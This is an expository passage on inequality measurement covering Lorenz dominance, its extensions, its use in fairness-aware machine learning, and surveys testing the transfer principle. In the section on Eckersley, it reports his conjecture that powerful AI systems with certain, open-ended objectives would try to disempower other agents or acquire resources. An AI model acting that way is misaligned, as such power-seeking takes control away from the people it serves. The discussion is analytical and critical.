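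The six-income example has the same problem. The running totals for x are 4, 9, 15, 22, 36 and 52. For y, after sorting, they are 3.4, 9.4, 15.5, 22, 36 and 52. The total for x is higher for the poorest person but lower for the poorest two, so the curves cross.

### Why a higher curve is enough

The mathematics goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities* (1934). Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, credit Atkinson's 1970 paper with linking Lorenz curves to transfers and to social welfare. Take two distributions x and y with the same number of people and the same total income. The following statements are equivalent:

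1. Transfers from richer to poorer people, none of which makes the donor the poorer of the two, can turn y into x (ignoring who has which income).
2. The sum u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) is at least as large as u(y₁) + … + u(yₙ) for every concave function u, meaning every u for which an extra unit of income never counts for more as income rises.
3. The Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below the Lorenz curve of y.

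Statement 1 implies statement 2 because a transfer moves income to someone for whom it counts at least as much as it did for the donor, so the transfer cannot lower the sum.

To get from 2 to 3, we only need the functions u(x) = min(x, z), which count a person's income up to a ceiling z. Let z be the income of the k-th poorest person in y. The sum for y is then the total income of its k poorest people, plus z for each of the other n − k. The sum for x is at most the total income of its k poorest people, plus z for each of the others. By 2, the sum for x is at least as large as the sum for y, so the k poorest people have at least as much in total in x as in y. This holds for every k, so the curve of x is nowhere lower than the curve of y.

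To get from 3 back to 1, we find the lowest position in y with too much income compared with x, and the nearest position below it with too little. We then move income from the higher position to the lower one until one of them matches x, and repeat. Each move is a richer-to-poorer transfer that fixes at least one position, so this takes at most n − 1 moves. For example, to get from society B to (30, 40, 50), the richest person first gives 10 to the middle one, which produces C, and then gives 10 to the poorest.

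Every index that satisfies anonymity and the transfer principle must therefore agree with a Lorenz ranking when the means are equal. As Cowell points out, this result holds even if the welfare function isn't a sum, so it also covers the Gini.

If the curves cross, some concave functions will rank one distribution higher and others will rank the other higher. Counting each income only up to 20 gives A a total of 50 and C a total of 60. Counting each income up to 55 gives A 120 and C 115. More careful measurement can't resolve this disagreement, because the two functions reflect different views about whose income matters.

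Comparing real countries requires axioms besides the transfer principle, and Schwartz and Winship explain the role of each in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*. The population principle lets us read the horizontal axis as a percentage of people, so we can compare countries of different sizes. Scale invariance lets us read the vertical axis as a percentage of income, so we can compare countries with different mean incomes. Someone who rejects scale invariance can therefore accept the ranking of B and C and still object to a Lorenz comparison of India and the United States.

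### When mean incomes differ

A rich society with a low Lorenz curve may be better for everyone than a poor society with a high one. The generalized Lorenz curve accounts for this by multiplying the ordinary curve by mean income. Its height after the k poorest people is their total income divided by the size of the *whole* population, so it ends at the mean.

Cowell's figures for American households, in 2004 dollars, show how the two curves can give opposite rankings. The heights below follow from the average income he gives for each fifth of households.

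| Poorest part of the population | Lorenz curve, 1974 | Lorenz curve, 2004 | Generalized curve, 1974 | Generalized curve, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 3.4% | $1,865 | $2,053 |
| 40% | 14.8% | 12.1% | $6,500 | $7,301 |
| 60% | 31.8% | 26.8% | $13,971 | $16,192 |
| 80% | 56.4% | 49.9% | $24,759 | $30,209 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $43,875 | $60,528 |

At these points, 1974 has the higher Lorenz curve and 2004 has the higher generalized curve. Inequality rose, and yet the poorest fifth also had more income than before. (Data for fifths could hide a crossing inside one of the groups.)

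Cowell credits Anthony Shorrocks's 1983 paper *Ranking Income Distributions* with the matching theorem. One distribution has a higher generalized Lorenz curve than another exactly when it has higher welfare under every sum of u(xᵢ) in which u is concave and increasing. The earlier argument needs only one extra step, for when x has more total income than y, which is to give the surplus to the richest person in y. This leaves the running totals of everyone else unchanged, and transfers can then turn the result into x.

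That addition also shows the criterion's assumption that a gift to the richest person is an improvement, however large the gap already is. Between 1974 and 2004, average income grew by 10 per cent in the bottom fifth and by 59 per cent in the top fifth. Someone who thinks that falling so far behind harms the poor has no reason to accept that welfare rose.

Moore makes a related complaint in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*. An observer who ranks countries by mean income and uses the Gini only to break exact ties hardly cares about equality, but will never contradict a generalized Lorenz ranking. Under this criterion, a society with a lower mean income cannot rank above another, however equal it is, and neither can a society whose poorest person is poorer.

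### How often dominance gives an answer

In 1970, Atkinson used income distributions that the economist Simon Kuznets had collected for twelve countries around 1950. Schwartz and Winship count 66 pairs of countries in these data, and the Lorenz curves cross in 50 of them. Dominance therefore ranks only 16 pairs (24 per cent), which they say is typical of the data they have worked with.

In the same data, the Gini and the coefficient of variation rank ten of the 66 pairs differently. Both satisfy the transfer principle, so all ten must be among the 50 pairs whose curves cross, and the two indices agree on the other 40. Dominance still leaves those 40 unranked, since another acceptable index may disagree with both. Disagreements are larger with indices outside the class. In the ranking of twelve countries, the Gini places India and Sweden seven positions apart, and the standard deviation of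 logarithms, which can violate the transfer principle, places them eight apart in the opposite order.

Generalized Lorenz curves do much better. Moore reports that Bishop, Formby and Thistle (1991), in *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions*, used them to rank about 82 to 84 per cent of the pairs in two international data sets. Most of this success comes from differences in wealth between countries. Bishop, Formby and Thistle also tried rank dominance, which compares the poorest person in one country with the poorest in the other, the second poorest with the second poorest, and so on, and requires one country to be ahead at every position. Rank dominance doesn't use the transfer principle, and it already ranked 75 to 78 per cent of the pairs. They concluded that much of the power of the generalized criterion "derives from efficiency preference rather than equity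 preference". Japan, a rich country, dominated 16 others, but the criterion couldn't rank it against nine.

A smaller share of pairs can be ranked when the distributions have more similar means. *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad, 2013) compared British household incomes in 14 years between 1994 and 2010. The generalized criterion ranked 45 of the 91 pairs of years. It ranked 2007 above every earlier year in the data, so anyone who likes higher incomes and dislikes inequality would judge 2007 better than those years.

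These curves are estimated from samples, so sampling error can create or hide a crossing. Eight of the 45 British rankings were not statistically significant. Beach and Davidson (2025), in *Empirically Implementing a Social Welfare Inference Framework*, provide formulas for testing dominance without assuming a particular shape for the income distribution. Applying them to Canadian census data, they find that economic well-being improved significantly for both women and men between 2000 and 2020. Inequality rose significantly until 2015 and then fell.

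Dominance can also help with data that have no unit. A life satisfaction score of 8 is better than a score of 4 but not necessarily twice as good, so means and shares of the total make little sense. Jenkins (2020), in *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data*, adapts generalized Lorenz curves to such scores. He shows that curves that don't cross correspond to the same ranking by every index in a class designed for ordinal data. In a comparison of six countries, he finds a substantial number of these unanimous rankings.

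### What extra assumptions can add

Economists have responded to crossing Lorenz curves by strengthening the transfer principle, usually with an axiom called transfer sensitivity. Chiu describes this axiom as a response to how few pairs of distributions can be ranked without it. The axiom gives a transfer across a given income gap more weight when it takes place among poorer people, so it can rank distributions that differ by one transfer that reduces inequality and another that increases it.

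Moving from society A to society C is such a case. One of the people on 55 gives 10 to the poorest, leaving incomes of 20, 45 and 55. Then the person on 45 gives 5 to the person on 55, leaving 20, 40 and 60. The helpful transfer is larger and reaches someone poorer, so every transfer-sensitive index ranks C as less unequal than A. This excludes the index that raises incomes to the tenth power, which ranked A as less unequal.

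The general test is third-order dominance, which *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008, written in 1973) applies to crossing Lorenz curves. For each income level z, the test adds up the squares of people's shortfalls below z. When distributions x and y have equal means, x passes the test against y if its total is no larger than y's at every z. Squaring gives extra weight to people far below z.

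When two distributions have equal means and their Lorenz curves cross only once, transfer sensitivity ranks the one whose curve starts higher as more equal if its variance is no larger. C's curve starts above A's and its variance is smaller (267 versus 450), so C ranks as more equal than A. B's curve also starts above A's, but B's variance is 467, so this test doesn't rank B above A. Going from A to B involves the same helpful transfer of 10 as going from A to C, but the harmful transfer that follows is 15 instead of 5. Transfer sensitivity alone doesn't determine whether that harm outweighs the benefit.

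In *Making Inequality Comparisons When Lorenz Curves Intersect*, Davies and Hoy (1994) extended the comparison of variances to curves that cross several times by comparing variances within the poorer parts of the two populations. Their condition turned out to be sufficient but not necessary, and a corrected version ranks more pairs of distributions.

In *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, Aaberge and Mogstad (2010) take into account the number of people between donor and recipient instead of the income gap. They use two sequences of criteria, both of which respect the transfer principle. Upward dominance compares the areas under two Lorenz curves from the left-hand end up to each point, so it gives priority to changes among the poor. Downward dominance compares the areas from each point to the right-hand end, so it gives priority to changes among the rich. If neither distribution dominates the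 other, the areas can be added up again in the same way, and each repetition, or "degree", strengthens that priority.

Downward and upward dominance rank societies A and B in opposite orders. Downward dominance ranks A as less unequal at the second degree, the first after ordinary Lorenz dominance, because B has a large gap at the top. Upward dominance does not rank them at the second degree, but at the third it ranks B as less unequal because A has a very poor person.

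The same thing happened with Norwegian men's earnings. Aaberge and Mogstad compared 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2005, after removing the top and bottom 1 per cent of incomes to avoid crossings caused by errors in the tails. Ordinary Lorenz dominance ranked six of the ten pairs of years, but not 1970 and 1980. Second-degree downward dominance makes 1980 the more equal year, while upward dominance favours 1970, but only at the 22nd degree or higher. In the extended Gini index corresponding to the 22nd degree, a person at the 30th percentile has 1,640 times the weight of the median person. Few people would endorse such weights, so the case for 1980 looks stronger. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about the weights, which using dominance was meant to avoid.

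In the British data, Aaberge and colleagues used versions of these criteria based on generalized Lorenz curves, for which the ordinary comparison counts as the second degree. Third-degree upward dominance added very little to the 45 pairs, whereas third-degree downward dominance, which they call a particularly powerful refinement, ranked all but one of the 91. This is partly because the height of a generalized curve near its right-hand end is almost exactly mean income, so a year with a lower mean can never rank above one with a higher mean under downward dominance. As the degree rises, downward dominance approaches a plain comparison of means, while upward dominance approaches a comparison of the poorest people.

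The choice between downward and upward dominance can change which policy ranks higher. Jobs First, a welfare programme in Connecticut, let recipients keep more of what they earned but imposed a 21-month time limit. A randomized trial compared it with the existing programme, AFDC. Jobs First ranks higher under third-degree downward dominance. A welfare function that fits this criterion puts it almost 11 per cent ahead and gives the person at the 30th percentile 1.4 times the weight of the person at the median. AFDC ranks higher under upward dominance, but only from the ninth degree, where the person at the 30th percentile gets about ten times the weight of the person at the median. Aaberge and colleagues worked from published estimates and could not test whether these results were statistically significant.

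An analyst who keeps raising the degree until an answer appears is choosing axioms for the results they give. It seems more honest to report the lowest degree that works in each direction and the weights it implies, and let readers decide whether they accept those weights.

### Is an incomplete ranking a defect?

Amartya Sen thought the gaps in the Lorenz ranking might be correct. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he argued that people's concept of inequality combines several ideas that sometimes give different rankings. We can be certain that one distribution is more unequal than another in some cases and have no settled view in others. A measure that ranks every pair is then more precise than the concept itself. Sen suggested looking at the rankings on which several reasonable measures agree, and accepting that the result will be incomplete. He later distinguished this incompleteness,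 which more thought won't remove, from the practical kind, where we act on the part of a ranking we have worked out so far.

Moore replies that a complete ranking with an explicit parameter has the advantage of letting everyone see how the results change with the parameter. This is right, but it isn't really an objection to Sen, because someone who varies the parameter and trusts only the results that stay the same is back to a partial ranking.

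Two distributions that Lorenz dominance leaves unranked aren't necessarily equally unequal. It doesn't rank A against B, and it still doesn't rank A against C, the distribution produced by transferring 10 within B. If we treated both pairs as ties, B and C would also have to be tied, but C is clearly less unequal than B.

This is a practical problem for a system that acts repeatedly. Suppose the system uses Lorenz dominance and treats unranked options as interchangeable. It can move from C to A and then from A to B, since dominance forbids neither move. It has then replaced C with B, which is worse by every index that satisfies the transfer principle. The system could prevent this by recording the options it has passed up and refusing any option that one of them dominates. It would then behave consistently, but its choices would depend on the order in which options came up.

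### Narrowing the options

Machine-learning researchers have used dominance to eliminate bad options before applying another criterion to the rest. Virginie Do and colleagues did this for recommender systems in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021). A recommender affects both the users who see a ranked list and the producers whose items compete for places on it. A set of rankings is Lorenz-efficient if no other feasible set gives a higher generalized Lorenz curve. Do and colleagues find such rankings by maximizing a concave welfare function. This works because, by the equivalence theorem, any solution with a higher generalized curve would also have higher welfare. Do and colleagues also prove that methods based on fairness constraints lack this guarantee. For instance, a recommender can satisfy a rule that producers must receive equal exposure by taking exposure from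 some without helping others.

The method still requires choosing a particular welfare function. Dominance guarantees that the solution isn't wasteful or needlessly unequal, but the function's curvature determines which of the efficient solutions the users get.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning leaves that last choice open. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes a single reward. In the multi-objective version, the system has several rewards, such as one for each group of people, and learns a set of policies. It usually discards a policy only if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. With many groups, this rule discards very few policies. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis et al., 2024) uses generalized Lorenz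 curves to discard more.

Suppose one policy gives two groups 9 and 3 and another gives them 6 and 7. Neither policy is better for both groups. But the worse-off group gets 3 under the first policy and 6 under the second, and the totals are 12 and 13, so the second policy has the higher curve and the first can be ruled out. This comparison relies on anonymity, which is harder to defend here than for incomes. If the first group is much larger, or has been promised priority, it matters which group gets the 9. Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter that moves the test gradually between the ordinary group-by-group comparison and the Lorenz comparison, and they try their method on public transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam.

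A set of undominated policies may still be too large for anyone to look through. Swati Gupta, Jai Moondra and Mohit Singh propose a smaller set in *Which Lp Norm is the Fairest?* (2023), which is about where to put facilities such as pharmacies. Let d₁, …, dᵣ be the distances that r groups must travel. A common objective is to minimize

(d₁ᵖ + … + dᵣᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is total distance, and as p grows it approaches the distance of the worst-off group. Gupta, Moondra and Singh avoid arguing about p by looking for a "portfolio", a short list of solutions that contains a nearly optimal one for every p. They show that the list needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of groups.

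This is because neighbouring values of p give similar scores. A solution that is optimal for p has a score at most r^(1/p − 1/q) times the best possible score for any larger value q. One can therefore lower 1/p from 1 to 0 in steps of 1/log r and compute one solution per step. Within each step, the factor is at most r^(1/log r) = e, about 2.7. For r = 1,000 groups, this takes seven solutions.

A guarantee within a factor of 2.7 is weak for someone who lives far from a pharmacy. By the same argument, guaranteeing a result within 10 per cent of the best takes 73 solutions, although this is a worst-case figure. In *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2025), Gupta, Moondra and Singh study this trade-off between the length of the list and the quality of the guarantee for wider classes of fairness objectives. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), Kim and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement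 learning. Their portfolios contain a nearly optimal policy for every power mean with an exponent of 1 or less. These power means are the equally-distributed equivalents behind the Atkinson indices, so the portfolio covers every value of the inequality-aversion parameter. Someone still has to pick a policy from the list, but they can compare a few concrete outcomes instead of debating an exponent.

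### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

With a portfolio, a person makes the final choice. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* instead proposes keeping uncertainty in the system's own objective. He argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates doctors' time. He starts from results in population ethics showing that no complete ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles, because the principles form a cycle. One principle requires outcome 1 to be better than outcome 2, another requires 2 to be better than 3, and so on, until the last requires the final outcome to be better than outcome 1.

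Eckersley considers two ways to loosen the objective. One is a partial ranking, in which some pairs are incomparable. He proves that leaving only one link of the cycle unranked is never enough, because the remaining links still form a chain between the two options in that link, and transitivity then ranks them. At least two of the principles must therefore be treated as uncertain.

The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings, so that the system might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another. In a cycle with m links, every complete ranking violates at least one link. The probabilities of violating each link therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/m or more. With four principles, there is at least one that the system has a 25 per cent or greater chance of violating. A cycle of three outcomes can meet the bound exactly. If the system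 gives equal probability to the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, from best to worst, it violates each link with probability one third.

The system in this example assigns probability two-thirds to 1 being better than 2, to 2 being better than 3, and to 3 being better than 1. If it always switched to the option more likely to be better, it would keep cycling through the three. One of Eckersley's decision rules avoids this by comparing all the options at once. The system takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise requests supervision. Here each outcome has a one-third chance of being best, so the system would request supervision.

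For partial rankings, Eckersley lists several things a system could do when it can't rank its options: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing has consequences too, and a hospital system that stops allocating beds can do more harm than one that uses a debatable index. Treating the options as equally good can lead to the slide from C to B. Asking a human seems the best default when there is time, but it works only if the human is also allowed to be undecided. Eckersley notes that existing systems treat a person's failure to choose between two actions as a sign that the person lacks information or finds them about equally good. The person may instead be torn between goals that can't be traded off.

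Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that systems with uncertain objectives will do so only to agents that probably threaten a wide range of goals. Certainty does remove one reason to leave room for people who disagree, but he offers no proof or experiment for either conjecture. A system that is uncertain how to rank A and B may still be certain that it needs more resources to pursue either. The theorems do establish how much uncertainty a system needs if its designers refuse to give up any of the conflicting principles. Designers who reject one of them can have a complete ranking, though Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to do so while people disagree about which one should go.

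## Surveys and philosophical cases that test the axioms

Lorenz rankings and nearly all common inequality indices depend on the transfer principle, the axiom that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality. Amartya Sen doubted both scale and translation invariance but was convinced of this axiom. If most people reject it, though, economists who impose it are closer to choosing a formula by fiat than they may think.

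Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked students this question in a study published in 1992. Jancewicz (2016), in *Income Inequalities*, describes their method and reviews the research that followed. The students, who had no training in inequality measurement, filled in a questionnaire in class. In the first part, they saw pairs of income lists and chose the more unequal list in each pair. In the second part, they read verbal descriptions of similar changes and could then reconsider their answers about the lists.

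One pair of lists was (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). In the second list, the person on 7 has given 1 to the person on 4, so the transfer principle requires that list to be less unequal. Only 35 per cent of the students agreed. Hey and Pasca (2009) report in *Inferring Social Preferences over Income Distributions through Axioms* that 42 per cent strongly disagreed and 22 per cent disagreed. Yet 60 per cent agreed when the questionnaire described such a transfer in words.

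### Which transfers people accept

The 1992 study and others like it tested several axioms at once. In those Jancewicz reviews, 49 to 60 per cent of respondents accepted the transfer principle when it was stated in words, and 13 to 54 per cent agreed with it when the question used lists of numbers. The lowest figure comes from the 1992 pair of lists with every income multiplied by 400. Later studies focused on transfers and offered several versions of the principle in words, including one limited to transfers from the richest to the poorest. In these studies, only 15 to 31 per cent of respondents supported the full version.

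Much of the variation in the numerical answers depends on who gives and who receives. Several studies started from the incomes (2, 5, 9, 20, 30) and moved 1 from a richer to a poorer person. The table shows how many respondents judged the result less unequal. In most studies, respondents compared two income lists at a time, but in one they placed all the lists on a scale from least to most unequal.

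| Transfer | Result | Comparing pairs | Using a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | (3, 5, 9, 20, 29) | 54–85% | 80% |
| Richest to second poorest | (2, 6, 9, 20, 29) | 47–67% | 73% |
| Second richest to second poorest | (2, 6, 9, 19, 30) | 40–48% | 60% |
| Middle to second poorest | (2, 6, 8, 20, 30) | 33–46% | 62% |

Anyone who accepts the transfer principle has to approve all four. Only 10 to 17 per cent of the people who compared pairs answered every question as the principle requires, and a third of those who used the scale did.

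The people who object have an understandable reason. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the person on 5 gives 1 to the person on 2. The incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the Gini falls from 0.32 to 0.29. But the poorest person has received nothing and is now alone at the bottom, 2 below the next person instead of 1, and the richest person has given nothing. The same thing happens in the 1992 pair, where the gap between the two poorest people grows from 3 to 4.

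Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, argue that rejecting such a transfer is not necessarily irrational. Respondents seem to care most about the worst-off person and to think that this person suffers when the person just above gets further ahead. Their judgment of a transfer between two people therefore depends on everyone else's income. This conflicts with the first step in deriving the Atkinson family, which is to treat welfare as a sum of separate contributions.

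### Solidarity transfers

If people object to leaving the poorest behind, a weaker axiom might suit them better. Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed three in 2006. Under the first, a transfer reduces inequality only if everyone poorer than a recipient receives the same amount. Under the second, everyone richer than a donor must give the same amount. The third imposes both conditions.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2025), in *Does the Gini index represent people’s views on inequality?*, tested these alternatives on a representative sample of the French population. In January 2021, 1,028 people compared lists of five incomes, such as (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) and (3, 6, 10, 14, 17), and said which was less unequal or whether the two were equivalent. Each person answered 44 questions, including four checks that compared an unequal list with one in which everybody had 10. Only 448 people got all four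 checks right.

A draft of the article, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), gives the following approval rates.

| Who gives | Who receives | Passed all checks | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest | The poorest | 67% | 45% |
| Someone else | The poorest | 59% | 42% |
| The richest | Someone else | 52% | 38% |
| Someone else | Someone else | 39% | 32% |

The published article reports that up to 50 per cent of respondents reject standard transfers, while the draft put the figure at 60 per cent. Either figure can mislead. In the draft's results for transfers that involve neither the richest nor the poorest, only 18 per cent of answers from people who passed the checks said that inequality had risen. Another 42 per cent were "equivalent", which was also the option for people who could not decide. About four in five answers are therefore compatible with a weak transfer principle, under which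 such a transfer never raises inequality.

The design also leaves some doubt about why people approved of the transfers. Every transfer moved a single unit between two people, so respondents never saw a whole group of poor people receive money. A respondent who likes to see the poorest person gain would give the same answers as one who believes in solidarity. Transfers from the richest to the poorest also involve the largest income gap, which could make them look more effective. But the size of the gap can't explain why respondents preferred helping the poorest to taxing the richest. With incomes of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the questions about both kinds of transfer involved the same gaps of 4, 8 and 12, yet approval was 58 per cent when the poorest received the money and 48 per cent when the richest gave it.

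Approval also varied with political opinion. When someone other than the richest gave money to the poorest, 65 per cent of people on the far left approved, compared with 56 per cent on the far right. When the richest gave money to someone other than the poorest, 48 per cent on the far left approved, compared with 55 per cent on the far right.

Weaker axioms rank fewer pairs. In the move from society B (20, 30, 70) to society C (20, 40, 60), the poorest person gains nothing. Somebody who insists that the poorest must share in any gain can therefore leave B and C unranked. An optimizer using only that person's axiom would have no basis for choosing between them, even though Lorenz dominance ranks C as more equal.

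### The median respondent and the Gini

Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated what weights each respondent gave to people at different ranks. For the 448 respondents who passed the checks, they compared the sum of individual utilities behind the Atkinson indices with the rank-weighted sum behind the extended Gini. The extended Gini model fitted better for about 70 per cent of these respondents. Its parameter, which is 2 for the ordinary Gini, had a median of 2.23 or 2.04, depending on the fitting algorithm.

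Hardly anyone is close to this median, though. With the first algorithm, the middle half of respondents have values from 1.31 to 6.31. In a society of five people, the poorest person would get 25 per cent of the total weight at the lower value and 76 per cent at the upper one.

A more flexible estimate, which does not force the weights to follow a one-parameter curve, gives these shares for five people:

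| Person | Gini | Median, first algorithm | Median, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Richest | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The draft said that the median person's preferences align "almost perfectly" with the Gini. The published article says "well", which fits these numbers better. In the first algorithm's estimate, the fourth person counts for more than the third, so a transfer from the fourth to the third would make things worse, contrary to the transfer principle. The median person is also a composite, because Aymeric and Magdalou took the median separately at each point of the weighting curve. Only 10 or 36 per cent of actual respondents, depending on the algorithm, had weights that never increase from poorer to richer, as the transfer principle requires.

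The Gini thus looks like a reasonable compromise between people who disagree. That supports, to some extent, using it in official statistics, where a country needs one number, but it is much weaker evidence that the Gini matches what people mean by inequality.

### Proportions and amounts

The surveys give even less support to a single view of how growth affects inequality. In 1992, Amiel and Cowell asked what happens to inequality when every income doubles and when everyone receives the same extra amount. Jancewicz reports which combinations of answers students chose in the numerical questions.

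| Doubling every income | Adding 5 to every income | Position | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Lowers inequality | Scale invariance | 37% |
| Raises inequality | No change | Translation invariance | 17% |
| Raises inequality | Lowers inequality | Between the two | 15% |
| No change | No change | Both at once | 9% |
| Lowers inequality | Lowers inequality | Dalton's | 8% |

The remaining answers, about one in seven, fit none of these positions. The 9 per cent who accepted both invariance axioms can't consistently accept the transfer principle as well. Amiel and Cowell suspected that some of them had chosen "the same" as a safe answer because the questionnaire had no "don't know" option.

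Across the studies that Jancewicz compares, including the one from 1992, support for scale invariance in a single numerical question ranged from 37 to 51 per cent, and support for translation invariance from 18 to 55 per cent. The highest figures for translation invariance come from Poland. Jancewicz suggests that this is because Polish respondents often take a statistics course that introduces the variance, which is translation invariant. If that is right, the surveys partly measure which formula people learned first.

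People's views may also depend on the income level. Amiel and Cowell (2001), in *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, asked students about proportional and equal additions at low, medium and high incomes, and found that the income level affected their rankings. Somebody might reasonably care about amounts when people are poor and about proportions when they are rich. An index like Ebert's, which has a parameter for adjusting its position between the two axioms, could represent some of these views, but a designer would still have to choose the parameter's value.

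### Confusion and wording

An economist can reply that respondents didn't understand the questions, and this is partly true. In about 38 per cent of answers to the French experiment's check questions, respondents failed to identify a list of five equal incomes as the less unequal one. Excluding everyone who made such a mistake raised approval across all transfers from 38 to 52 per cent.

Jancewicz adds that respondents often don't notice that a transfer has taken place. They see regular steps of 3 in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13), and the second list breaks that pattern, so some of them judge the shape of the whole list without considering who gave what to whom.

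But confusion alone would not make people favour the poorest so consistently. In the French experiment, excluding the people who failed the checks does not change the order of approval, and the student surveys show a similar pattern. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that few of Amiel and Cowell's respondents wanted to change their numerical answers after reading the principle in words.

Stated agreement with a principle is also fairly weak evidence. Hey and Pasca paid 105 people in Italy to say which principles they accepted, and one participant's principles then determined how €150 would be divided among ten people. Participants accepted the transfer principle 59 per cent of the time, close to the figure from Amiel and Cowell's unpaid question. They accepted the Lorenz principle, which is mathematically the same requirement, 77 per cent of the time. They accepted its reverse, which favours distributions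 that give larger shares to the richest, 58 per cent of the time. These figures imply that in at least 36 per cent of cases people endorsed both the Lorenz principle and its reverse.

Hey and Pasca suggest, more charitably, that participants could have applied one principle first and then another to the remaining options. They also suggest that people may believe a principle in general but allow themselves exceptions, and that researchers may have concentrated on the exceptions. They may be right, but an optimizer applies its formula to every case, including the exceptions.

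Changing the question can reverse whether the transfer principle gets more support when presented in numbers or in words. When Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students which income list would make a community better off, instead of which was more unequal, 47 per cent followed the principle with numbers and 33 per cent in words. In another experiment, by Wulf Gaertner and Ceema Namazie, 63 per cent accepted a transfer from the richest to the poorest. With the same numbers, this rose to 85 per cent when an introduction suggested that income differences were large, and to 75 per cent when it suggested that they were small.

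The problem is worse for anyone who wants to estimate an inequality-aversion parameter from a survey. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a Finnish study that estimated the Atkinson parameter in two ways. Some questions proposed taxing high earners to help low earners, with part of the money lost in the transfer. Most respondents rejected the transfer even in the version designed for a parameter of 0.5, which puts the median below that value. Other questions offered two possible outcomes of wage negotiations, one more equal and one with a higher average. The answers put the median above 3. Respondents may have been defending the status quo in the tax questions, or they may have felt that taxes take away what people have earned. A designer could use this survey to justify either a very mild or a very egalitarian objective.

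Sen's view of inequality as a partial ranking explains some of the instability. He wrote that the concept "is not geared to making fine distinctions", and the 1992 pair requires one, since the transfer lowers the Gini only from 0.34 to 0.33. Jancewicz's study with the scale fits Sen's view. Only 3 per cent of respondents ordered the lists exactly as the Gini does, but the correlation between the Gini and the respondents' average answer was 0.95.

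### How the metric shown changes the answer

The statistics people read can also influence how unequal they think a society is. Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026), in *The Metric is the Message?*, showed 1,246 Americans the full income distributions of six countries, two of them fictitious. Some participants saw only the distribution. Others also saw one statistic: the Gini, the income share of the top 10 per cent, the share of the bottom 40 per cent, or the Palma ratio, which is the top share divided by the bottom share. All participants rated how unequal and how fair each country was from 0 to 10, and set a tax rate that might be applied to the pay of real workers.

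Seeing the Gini lowered perceived inequality by about 0.45 points and raised fairness ratings by 0.36, compared with seeing no number. Seeing the top 10 per cent share raised perceived inequality by 0.26, lowered fairness ratings by 0.30, and led participants to choose tax rates about 4 percentage points higher. The Palma ratio had no clear effect. All participants could see the same distributions, so the differences came from the number printed beside them.

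Switching from the Gini to the top share changed participants' taxes by only 3.5 percentage points, but Siniakova and colleagues calculate that this matches the effect of a rise of 0.12 to 0.17 in the Gini itself, roughly the difference between the Netherlands and Argentina. The equivalent rise is so large partly because participants barely adjusted their taxes to the distribution, adding 2 to 3 points for every 0.1 on the Gini. The experiment also doesn't show whether people reacted to the group that a statistic mentions or to how large the number looks. A Gini of 0.59 may seem smaller than a share of 46 per cent, although both describe the United States.

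Expertise only partly reduced the effect of the choice of metric. Among 255 academics and policy specialists, those who saw the Gini rated countries about half a point less unequal than those who saw the top share, but their fairness ratings and tax choices did not differ significantly. These experts also overestimated, by a factor of three, how differently the public would react to the two metrics.

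Siniakova and colleagues studied 39 newspapers from eight countries and found that those with left-leaning readers mention top shares more often, relative to the Gini, than those with right-leaning readers. A government that imposes one index may therefore influence the public opinion that it later cites to support that index.

### Temkin's complaints

The philosopher Larry Temkin offers another explanation for the disagreements. In a 1986 article and a 1993 book, both called *Inequality*, he argues that inequality has several aspects. On his account, people who are worse off than others have a complaint, and the seriousness of a society's inequality depends on these complaints. One can measure a complaint against the best-off person, the average, or everyone who is better off. One can then add the complaints up, perhaps giving extra weight to large ones, or look only at the largest.

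In *Measure of Morality*, Wei (2026) asks which distribution is worse, (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1). More people are badly off in the second society. In the first, one person bears the whole burden while everyone else does well, which Wei thinks could look like collective cruelty. The table applies Temkin's three comparisons to both distributions.

| Complaint measured against | (10, 10, 10, 1): largest | (10, 10, 10, 1): total | (10, 1, 1, 1): largest | (10, 1, 1, 1): total |
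|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off person | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Average | 6.75 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| Everyone better off | 27 | 27 | 9 | 27 |

The second society is worse if we add up complaints against the best-off person. The first is worse if we look at the largest complaint against the average or against everyone better off. The two societies tie on the other three comparisons.

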